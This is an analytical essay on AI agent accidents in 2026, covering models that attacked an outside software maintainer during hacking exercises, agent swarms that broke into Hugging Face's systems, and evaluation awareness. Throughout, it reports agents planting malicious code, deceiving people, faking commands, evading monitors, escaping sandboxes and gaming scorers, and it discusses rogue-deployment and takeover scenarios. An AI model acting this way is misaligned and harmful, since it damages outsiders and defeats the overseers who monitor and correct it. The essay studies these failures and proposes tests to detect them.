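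Anthropic also reran the research model with instructions saying that it could end the task, without penalty, if a fault had made the task impossible. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. It had apparently preferred quitting to attacking strangers, but not strongly enough to stop work when the instructions gave it no official way to quit. The early Opus 4.6 showed the same preference in the incident itself, where it repeatedly tried to give up.

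### Models that name the harm when asked

UK AISI's investigation addresses premise 4 even more directly, because it compares what a model does with what it says about the same situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from the point in the worst run just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the full record with a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. The researchers first replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" for the maintainer, with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

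The researchers started two tests from each edited summary. In one, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment. In the other, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four statements added, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 added, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns, though the researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it continued in 3 of 25.

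Five other models showed a similar gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never did. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

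This closely resembles Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want and doesn't care, although a model that answers a question correctly may not have had the answer in mind while it was working. The models mentioned harm to real people or systems in their chains of thought in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In many of the other runs, the model may never have considered the answer it would have given if asked. We would call a driver negligent for failing to notice a school, and reckless for noticing it and speeding up anyway. Both negligence and recklessness seem to occur here, and both satisfy premise 4, which requires only that visible harm fails to stop the system.

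Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. In 12% it cited the date being in 2026, although that was the actual year. In 17% it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. It thus used the rule against attacking outsiders, which should have stopped it, as evidence that the maintainer wasn't one.

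Järviniemi and colleagues think a drive to complete assigned tasks probably motivates this reasoning, though they had no access to the training that might have produced it. More capable models may be better at constructing such arguments. In this test, Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than weaker Claude models did, but some later models gave fewer, so capability alone doesn't explain them.

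### How often models do this from a fresh start

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that didn't start from a half-finished attack and could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The UK researchers ran 100 simulated scenarios of their own, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

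| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 stands out in both sets of tests. Results for the other models differ greatly between the two sets, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and used an automated tester that tried to draw out bad behaviour. A figure such as 31% therefore does not estimate how often Opus 5 would attack someone in normal use. The newer Claude models did better in both sets, though it is unclear whether this was because of better training or because they more often suspected a test. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model also carried out such attacks, and did so more often than its predecessors.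 It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, although in 89% it had also written that the results of its commands were fabricated.

Anthropic's replication has the same problem. In every run where a Claude model did something severely harmful, it had correctly written that the setting was fake in some respect. But a model's statement that its victims aren't real is poor evidence that it would spare real ones, because Mythos 5 had written the same thing about real people in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has recognised that it is in a simulation.

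### The case for a milder reading

Anthropic considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. In each of its four cases a single copy of the model worked alone, unlike OpenAI's agents, which had coordinated. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. Their task was to break into systems, and they had good reason at the outset to think they were allowed to attack everything within reach. The normal safeguards were off, and Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked all three incidents it examined closely.

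Not all of this applies to the UK case, where Mythos 5 did try to disguise its activity, and one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The lack of aims beyond the exercise is evidence against hidden ambitions, but the argument that a model could cause catastrophe by accident doesn't depend on it having such ambitions.

Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. Its own tests only partly support this. In simulated software and data jobs that couldn't be finished within the model's closed environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Some models therefore do this outside hacking exercises too, but greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to it.

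Monitoring is less reassuring than the filters. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the same biased reasoning that let the model continue also led the monitor to treat the activity as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half.

The best evidence for the milder reading is that most of these models stopped readily under the right conditions. A plain statement, a notice refusing access or a working way to quit was often enough. Their concern for other people was therefore real in the sense that it could change what they did, and developers can easily supply many of those conditions. But a model working alone will sometimes have only indirect signs that it is hurting someone, and Mythos 5 explained away signs of that kind. The experiments also varied how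 clear the harm was but not how severe it was. The victims stood to lose data or control of a software project, so we can't tell from the results whether the same models would have explained away signs that people might die.

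## From a local accident to a catastrophe

The agent accidents of 2026 cost people files, private data, money and a good deal of repair work. As far as anyone knows, they didn't kill anybody. Premise 5, that the harm reaches catastrophic scale before people stop it, therefore has no real example behind it, and the case for it depends on what would happen if the same kinds of failure grew. A rough formula shows what could grow:

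$$D \approx f \cdot N \cdot r \cdot T$$

Here $D$ is the lasting damage, $N$ is the number of copies failing in the same way, $r$ is the damage each copy does per hour, $T$ is the number of hours before people stop them, and $f$ is the share of the damage that nobody can undo. An agent's reach and speed determine $r$, and an agent that resists correction makes $T$ longer. Real damage doesn't grow this steadily, but the formula shows how one factor can offset another. For example, twenty times as many copies do the same lasting damage if people stop them in a twentieth of the time.

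### What would have to grow

In the file deletions, agents damaged only what their users had given them access to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access to much more than anyone had allowed. OpenAI reports that one of them took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud company, which gave it a base for later attacks. On Hugging Face's servers, agents collected credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud accounts across four regions. Permissions therefore no longer reliably limit what an agent can access. But the agents reached only computer systems whose failure would be expensive without killing anyone.

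An agent's speed matters only relative to how quickly people detect what it is doing. After one agent worked out how a malicious upload could make Hugging Face's server hand over unrelated files, hundreds of others were using the method within hours, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI was slow to notice the attack mainly because it wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations, not because the agents were superhumanly fast. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would make $T$ much smaller, provided the monitor detects the danger, which Anthropic's monitor mostly failed to do with Mythos 5.

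Many copies of a model can do more damage together than they would separately, because they share what they find. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes agents in a separate evaluation that took no part in the Hugging Face attack but found keys the attackers had left in a shared cache. They used the keys to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Copies also interfere with each other. One agent's hijacked machines kept writing to a shared dataset despite requests to pause, which blocked another agent's work. A few agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

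Most of the damage in 2026 was reversible, since companies can cancel stolen passwords and rebuild servers. But they can't reliably take back private data once it is public, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. It would be more serious if a model copied its own parameters to outside machines, because its developer could no longer switch off every copy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule out such copying after July 12, though he doubted it had happened.

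Resistance to correction is the condition the incidents came least close to meeting. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the July attacks, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR judged that their observed abilities fell well short of what an agent would need to survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

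The July agents went somewhat further. Wijk and colleagues found that agents faked commands in more than 7% of the records they studied, appearing to run one command while running another. All of these fakes were tests that a reader could easily spot. The attack also ended rather easily. Most of the agents, including the coordinators, stopped at once early on July 12, for reasons nobody knows, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

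### A runaway inside an AI company

These conditions could combine in two different ways. In a runaway, one agent or group gets out of control while working on a particular task. In a drift, many systems each pursue some measurable stand-in for what people want, and people lose control so gradually that nobody could say when it happened.

A runaway could be catastrophic even if the agents had no plan to gain power. For example, while looking for a test answer, they might accidentally disable something that people's lives depend on. But researchers have paid more attention to runaways that begin inside AI companies, where agents work close to the computers, code and training runs that produce their successors.

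METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR considered the agents' capabilities, whether they might attempt it, and whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

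Events in July fit that forecast fairly well, since agents set up large-scale unauthorised operations but didn't keep control of Hugging Face's systems. METR's evidence is limited, however, because the companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without explanation before approving the release of their private information. METR also acknowledges that needing good relations with them affected some of its judgement calls, although it stands by its conclusions.

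Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the July attack for METR, describes how a rogue deployment might grow into a takeover. In her scenario, the agents recruit newer, more capable models, and together they weaken the company's security and monitoring. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to AI agents, until the group effectively controls how the next systems are built. Such a takeover could still count as an accident in the broad sense if the agents wanted control only to protect their test scores. But every step requires agents to pursue a shared aim across many tasks and several generations of models. The July agents shared an aim for only a few days, and many of them readily changed goals.

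### Drift towards what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the argument for drift in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error is good at improving anything people can measure, and much worse at improving what they care about when the two differ. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. As systems trained this way take over more of the economy and government, they could improve all the indicators while the things those indicators were meant to track get worse.

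A small model shows why this could look like success for a long time. Suppose a system that runs a police force has $E$ units of effort and wants to reduce reported crime. If it spends $x$ units on preventing crime, reports fall by $2\sqrt{x}$, because the easiest crimes to prevent come first. Each unit spent on discouraging people from reporting crimes cuts reports by 0.5. The total reduction is

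$$2\sqrt{x} + \tfrac{1}{2}(E - x)$$

which is largest at $x = 4$, if the system has that much effort to spend. A system with four units or fewer therefore does only honest work. A system with ten units still puts four into prevention and spends the other six on discouraging reports. Reports are now down by 7 instead of 4, yet the more capable system prevents no more crime than the weaker one did. People who watched the weaker system would have had good reason to trust it.

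The remedy is to measure something else as well, such as how many people say in surveys that they have been victims. Societies do this all the time, and it often works. Christiano worries that the systems would learn to influence the new measures too, and that human reasoning would eventually fail to keep up with manipulation that improves by trial and error. In the essay's second half, some systems come to seek influence because influence helped them score well in training. They behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Then a shock such as a war or natural disaster sets off a series of failures across automated systems, and people can no longer recover control, so drift can end in something much like a runaway.

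Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, describes how ordinary commercial decisions could lead to catastrophe. In this scenario, companies start with systems for jobs such as customer service and fix the obvious problems, which improves the products. Later they try open-ended instructions, such as designing a car that outsells current ones or finding a profitable trading strategy, and reinforce whatever human judges consider successful. Some systems then fake research data, steal from bank accounts or emotionally manipulate the people training them. The companies train against each kind of misbehaviour, and reported incidents become rare. But the training has mostly taught the systems to avoid getting caught, which requires them to plan further ahead, and some of those plans may include disempowering people.

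The incidents of 2026 are much better evidence for runaways than for drift. They show that models exploit faulty scores, which drift also requires, but in each case investigators could identify an agent, a victim and a date. Drift would leave no such event to investigate. It would also be slow and require people to keep handing over decisions whose results they couldn't check, so they would have many chances to stop. Whether they would stop depends partly on how well they respond to accidents.

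### Do small accidents give enough warning?

The case for reassurance is that weaker systems fail before stronger ones and do less harm when they fail. On this view, people notice the harm and correct the fault, so by the time a system is capable of causing a catastrophe, developers have removed the faults that could lead to one.

Something like this has happened with chatbots and mental health. Platformer reports that the evaluation lab Transluce tested several generations of chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. GPT-4o explicitly endorsed suicide in 2% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3%, while current models from leading developers never did. GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of chats, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the correction followed a string of deaths and lawsuits, and Grok 4.5 still reinforced delusions 36% of the time. Correcting models after people have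 died can prevent a catastrophe only if the harm starts small.

OpenAI also took expensive steps after July. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. By then, nearly 1,400 technology company employees had asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. These responses suggest that not everyone ignores warnings.

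But OpenAI handled the warnings before July badly. On July 4, heavy agent activity brought down the internal service that agents were using as a message board. OpenAI's security team blocked one known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board. The staff leading this response didn't know what the messages meant, although another team had seen some of them in May. The security team dealt with what looked like an ordinary security problem, and the evaluations resumed. But the fixes hadn't changed the agents' behaviour, and the agents had a new message board on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service.

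The opinion piece *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* argues that the public might never have learned of the attack if Hugging Face hadn't disclosed it. Hugging Face went public first, on July 16. Different activity set off OpenAI's own alarm three days later, so OpenAI might well have discovered the attack anyway, but nothing guaranteed that it would tell anyone.

Karnofsky's concern about fixes that hide symptoms is harder to test. The rate of misbehaviour a developer sees is the true rate multiplied by the chance of catching it. Suppose 10% of runs go wrong and monitors catch 80% of those, so staff see problems in 8% of runs. If training halves the true rate but also teaches models to hide misbehaviour, so that monitors catch only 10% of it, staff see problems in 0.5% of runs, a sixteenfold drop. There isn't much sign of this yet, because the July agents were mostly trying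 to fool an automatic scorer, not people. But investigators use the same kinds of records, so a technique that fools a scorer could fool them too.

*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that nobody can properly analyse what went wrong inside an AI, because developers grow these systems instead of designing them part by part. That claim is too strong to justify dismissing warnings. Anthropic couldn't read Mythos 5's motives directly, but it reran the model with altered evidence and learned which facts would make it stop. Developers can use findings like that without fully understanding how the model works internally.

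### How quickly the warnings go out of date

Even a correct fix may arrive too late if models improve faster than developers can learn from the models' failures. METR tracks improvement by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

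If a developer takes $L$ months to understand a problem, the time horizon grows in the meantime by a factor of

$$2^{L/3.6}$$

OpenAI's agents left their first message on May 12, and OpenAI connected its models to the attack on July 20, about ten weeks later. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 56% in that time, and tenfold in a year. A developer that always takes ten weeks to understand a failure will be correcting models noticeably weaker than the ones it is training.

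METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, that the people used for comparison are closer to new hires than to experienced employees, and that METR's tasks are much tidier than most real work. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can safely work alone for 27 hours. But METR also says that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent might do more than three working days' worth of hacking while its supervisor sleeps.

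The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises the larger objection that, at 80% reliability, the horizons people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

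Progress also varies by type of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. This weakness should slow the kind of runaway that depends on long-term strategy, because keeping a rogue deployment running for months against human opposition takes judgement. It offers less protection against an agent that breaks into a critical system to finish a task, because success at breaking into software is easy to check, which lets developers readily train models to get better at it.

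AI may also be speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI doing AI research, though with some uncertainty. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation could easily be wrong, but even at the current pace developers would have much less time to learn from accidents.

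### How close 2026 came

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. By this it meant that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no person directed. The incident establishes that such behavior is now possible.

Cotra went further, writing in a post that Platformer quotes that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by way of the AI company itself. She was comparing it with the simpler reward hacks known six months earlier in terms of the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition and time span of their goals, and their deceptiveness. She thought another jump of the same size could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. She expected the most advanced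 agents to be capable of starting such a deployment within six months, by early 2027. The incident appears on the Dwarkesh Podcast under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

Her estimate is a judgement of distance, not a probability of takeover, and nobody knows whether the second half of the distance is as easy to cover as the first. It is most convincing about the agents' behaviour, since hundreds of them cooperated for days on an attack that many of them recognised as unauthorised. It is less convincing about their ability to keep what they gained. They lost their access to Hugging Face within days, and they were trying to satisfy a scorer, not to escape human control. The biggest gap in the evidence is the week after July 12, when agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own cluster, because the independent investigators weren't allowed to examine it.

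Responses from two people at Anthropic broadly supported Cotra's concern. Jack Clark, one of its founders, worried that AI systems may be better than people at coordinating, and much faster. Ethan Perez, who leads its alignment team, wrote that no lab had a robust solution and that the right response was to act "as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". Both supported a coordinated slowdown, so they had reasons to say this beyond the one incident.

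Sceptics often replied that nobody should have been surprised, because the agents did what training on scores encourages. They may well be right about the cause, but that isn't reassuring about the next incident, because developers still train models on scores and give them hard tasks. Sceptics also argued, more convincingly, that ordinary engineering would have prevented this attack. Running the existing monitors and properly isolating the test machines would probably have been enough.

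### Whether accidents are the lesser danger

Someone could accept all of this and still rank accidents low among their worries, because an agent that causes harm by accident has no reason to make the harm large. It has to come across a dangerous system while looking for something else, and it may stop once it has what it needs. A person who wants to kill many people would choose the target deliberately, act when nobody is watching, and prefer irreversible damage. Such a person tries to raise every factor in the formula at once. OpenAI warned in August that others may deliberately use abilities like those of its July agents, and that the resulting attacks could be faster, larger and better coordinated than human ones.

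The same reasoning applies to an AI system that seeks control for its own sake. It would plan ahead to avoid detection and shutdown, whereas the July agents mostly ignored these risks. Salib and Goldstein worry more about people and AI systems competing for scarce resources. In such a conflict, each side could fully understand the other, so better instructions wouldn't remove the cause.

These are good reasons to think that an accident, once begun, is less likely than a deliberate attack to become catastrophic. Accidents could still be the greater danger overall, because they can begin far more often. Companies create the conditions for one whenever they carelessly test or deploy a persistent agent on a hard task behind a weak boundary, whereas a deliberate attack requires someone who wants mass harm and has access to a capable model. An accident can also make the other dangers more likely.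 Rewarding an agent for gaining access may teach it to seek access in general, as Karnofsky fears, and criminals can use any stolen credentials that an agent publishes to help its peers.

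## What evidence would tell the two views apart

On the optimistic view, current models' lapses are habits that better training can remove, while on the instrumental view they come from the pursuit of hard goals. Either view can explain most of what happened in 2026, so to choose between them we need observations that are likely under one and unlikely under the other.

The table lists candidates for each premise of the accident argument. Both views predict the observations in the last column, so those settle nothing.

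| Premise | Optimistic view predicts | Instrumental view predicts | Against the optimistic view | Against the instrumental view | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The stated goal differs from what people meant | Developers find and fix most faulty scores | Stronger models find faults that developers missed | New exploits keep appearing in carefully checked scores | Exploits become rare although models get better at finding them | Instructions leave things out |
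| 2. The system acts on the statement | Models follow the evident meaning, even when it costs them success | Models follow the meaning only while it costs them little | Cheating rises with difficulty in models that can say what the user wants | Models admit failure on hard tasks unlike any in training | Good behaviour on easy jobs |
| 3. Harmful means become attractive | Harmful means stay rare, whether or not they help | Models use them mainly when they help | Rule-breaking rises when the honest route is closed | Rule-breaking is as common when it can't help | Cheating on tasks like those where training rewarded it |
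| 4. The system does not stop | Models hold back more as signs of harm build up | Models explain the signs away until one is undeniable | Attacks continue at the same rate as the signs build up | Attacks fall in step with the signs | Stopping after a plain order |
| 5. The harm becomes catastrophic | The worst incidents get smaller as developers learn | The worst incidents get larger as models gain ability and access | Severity grows despite repeated fixes | Severity falls while ability and access grow | No catastrophe so far, and more incidents as use grows |

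The table uses a mild version of the instrumental view, in which a model's goal lasts as long as its task. A strict maximiser would ignore a plain order to stop, but Mythos 5 usually obeyed one.

Some of this evidence already exists, and it is mixed. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents broke rules more often when they were stuck, which counts against the optimistic view on premise 3, but two of the ten models never broke one. On premise 4, Mythos 5 kept attacking as signs of harm built up, whereas Opus 4.7 mostly stopped after a notice denying it access. Results from one model are therefore only weak evidence about models in general, and better tests would have to measure the same behaviour across many models.

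### Tests that change one thing at a time

One test gives a model a task it can't finish honestly, with and without an accepted way to give up. We know that an official way to report being stuck reduces rule-breaking, but that fits both views, because the model loses very little by using it. A more informative test would penalize giving up. In successive versions of the test, the instructions could offer full credit for an honest report of failure, then half, then none. The penalty at which the model starts breaking rules would measure how much weight it gives the rules compared with finishing. If developers keep training models to be persistent, the instrumental view predicts that this penalty will shrink from one generation to the next, while the optimistic view predicts that it will stay the same or grow.

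A second test keeps the goal fixed and adds evidence of harm. Järviniemi and colleagues have already varied how clear the harm is, so the next step is to vary how severe it would be. A model that weighs harm sensibly should accept a 5% chance of deleting a stranger's test file more readily than a 5% chance of cutting off a hospital. If it goes ahead equally often in both cases, it isn't taking severity into account, and the mildness of the 2026 incidents would be no reason to expect it to avoid severe harm.

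Comparing a model before and after more reinforcement learning tests directly whether that training causes cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with four pairs of open-weight models, and also finds that models exploit faulty tasks slightly more often when they reason for longer. But this comparison alone can't separate the two views, because both predict that faulty scores will teach cheating. Developers would have to train one copy of a model on faulty scores and another on carefully cleaned ones, using equally long and difficult tasks. The optimistic view predicts that the second copy will stay cooperative. If that copy also becomes more willing to break rules, pursuing hard goals is enough to cause the problem, even without faulty scores.

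Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning records, but such reasoning didn't become more common during training. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the instrumental account, in which more training on tasks steadily produces more excuses for finishing them.

Testers can also offer a harmful means both when it helps with the task and when it doesn't. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made a shortcut useless only in a version where the rules allowed it, so their comparison shows that agents respond to usefulness but not that they break rules for it. The study lacked a version with a forbidden shortcut that couldn't help with the task. Agents that use such a shortcut anyway are making errors or following a habit. If they use forbidden shortcuts only when doing so helps, they are behaving as the instrumental view predicts, especially if training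 never rewarded that kind of shortcut.

The last comparison is between successive generations of models on tasks that none of them has seen. In the 100 simulated hacking scenarios, the rate at which OpenAI's models tried to deliver malicious code rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Garriga-Alonso expected greater capability to reduce misbehaviour that comes from confusion about what people want, but here the rate rose with each generation. GPT-5.5's score doesn't show much restraint, because when it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 also scored 0%, but it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Part of the rise across OpenAI's models may therefore come from a greater ability to carry out attacks. Testers could check by giving every model a working attack and seeing which ones use it.

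The tasks have to be unseen because developers learn from old ones. After the incidents, Anthropic added a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution, a combination it had never tested. It also published the full record of the Mythos 5 attack, which may end up in later models' training data. A new model could then do well on such an exercise because it recognises the scenario. Testers should also include tasks other than hacking, since the UK results all come from hacking. Anthropic has seen something similar in a business exercise, where Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices after it had called the practice unethical.

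### What spoils the tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's belief that somebody is testing it, can make a test exaggerate or understate the danger. The model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt, or hold back because it thinks the testers want to see whether it behaves well. In one run of *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Only 11 of the 1,680 runs contained a clear remark of this kind, but a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

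Researchers disagree about how much it matters when a model suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found stated awareness of a test had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test made models less likely to take covert actions. These findings can all be true of different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

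The effect may not show in what the model writes. In another study covered in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, models trained on invented documents describing how evaluations work then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in real use. The type hints then show that the model is treating something as a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention one. This works only for a model trained this way, but researchers can use it to check their other methods against a known answer.

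Tests of large harms are also the easiest to recognise as fake, because testers can't ethically put a real hospital at risk. The most realistic tests involve small harms, such as moving another team's cloud credits. Even a model that can't tell that a particular test is fake might learn from experience that dramatic situations usually are. Models also sometimes raise the possibility of a simulation when the task is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models did this in 0.76% of its internal work.

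A model's stated reasoning may not show why it acted. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted UK AISI as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". Questioning the model didn't resolve this. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, judging only the results of Mythos 5's commands, found evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. Mythos 5's answers followed the progress of the attack instead of the evidence. Resampling experiments don't rely on such answers.

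### Why the newer Claude models attacked less

In the UK scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none of 300. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents Anthropic and UK AISI as disagreeing about whether the newer models did better because of their training or because they suspected a test. The optimists' view depends on the training explanation. If the models suspected a test, we can learn little from their good results about how they would behave with real victims.

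Anthropic found less biased reasoning in newer models, with the lowest rates in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, on an evaluation it had kept out of training. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning also reduced biased reasoning. This second result is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models because it comes from an experiment on the cause, but it measures how a model reasons, not whether it attacks anyone. Anthropic offers better training only as a hypothesis.

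UK AISI reports that the newer models noticed the test far more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. The two positions are compatible, since the models could have become both better aligned and more likely to notice the test.

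A rough calculation shows how much suspicion it would take to explain the whole drop. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did. If it suspects a test in a share $a$ of runs, unrelated to how tempting the attack is, then

$$0.003 = (1-a)\times 0.60$$

so $a$ would have to be 99.5%. The requirement is lower if suspicion tends to arise in the very runs where the model would have attacked. In the extreme case, suspicion in about 60% of runs would be enough.

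cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives figures for a different set of tests, Anthropic's automated behavioural audits. Tools that read the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to an actual choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's audit records, 36% of Opus 5.5's, and 43% of those of the newer Mythos 5.2. If the figure for Mythos 5.1 applied to the UK scenarios, suspicion couldn't explain the whole drop, and training or something else must have helped. But the UK scenarios may be easier to recognise than an average audit. cheema also points out that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 says almost nothing about which way awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

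Comparing against Mythos 5 also exaggerates the improvement, because Mythos 5 did so badly that almost any successor would have looked better. Opus 4.8, an older model, had a rate of only 8%, though it often ran out of room before finishing.

Several experiments would help resolve the dispute:

- Testers could tell Mythos 5 that the exercise may be a test of its alignment. If its attacks fall from 60% to almost nothing, suspicion alone could produce the newer models' record. If it keeps attacking, suspicion is a poor explanation.
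- They could suppress the internal signs of suspicion in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and see whether the attacks return. In earlier work that *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reviews, suppressing these signs increased misbehaviour. Testers would also need to disturb unrelated activity by the same amount, because any rough interference might make a model behave worse.
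- Anthropic could train two copies of one model, with and without the extra alignment exercises, and measure both attacks and awareness in each. This would show whether the exercises make the model more considerate or better at spotting tests.

If attacks stay rare after suppressing the model's suspicion that it is in a test, on scenarios that neither model has seen, the optimistic view becomes much stronger. If they return, developers have been measuring the wrong thing. If the result falls in between, the useful number would be the attack rate without suspicion, which nobody has published. Developers should want what cheema calls evaluation invariance, which means that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test.

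### What a count of zero shows

Even a perfect test can't prove that a rate is zero. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

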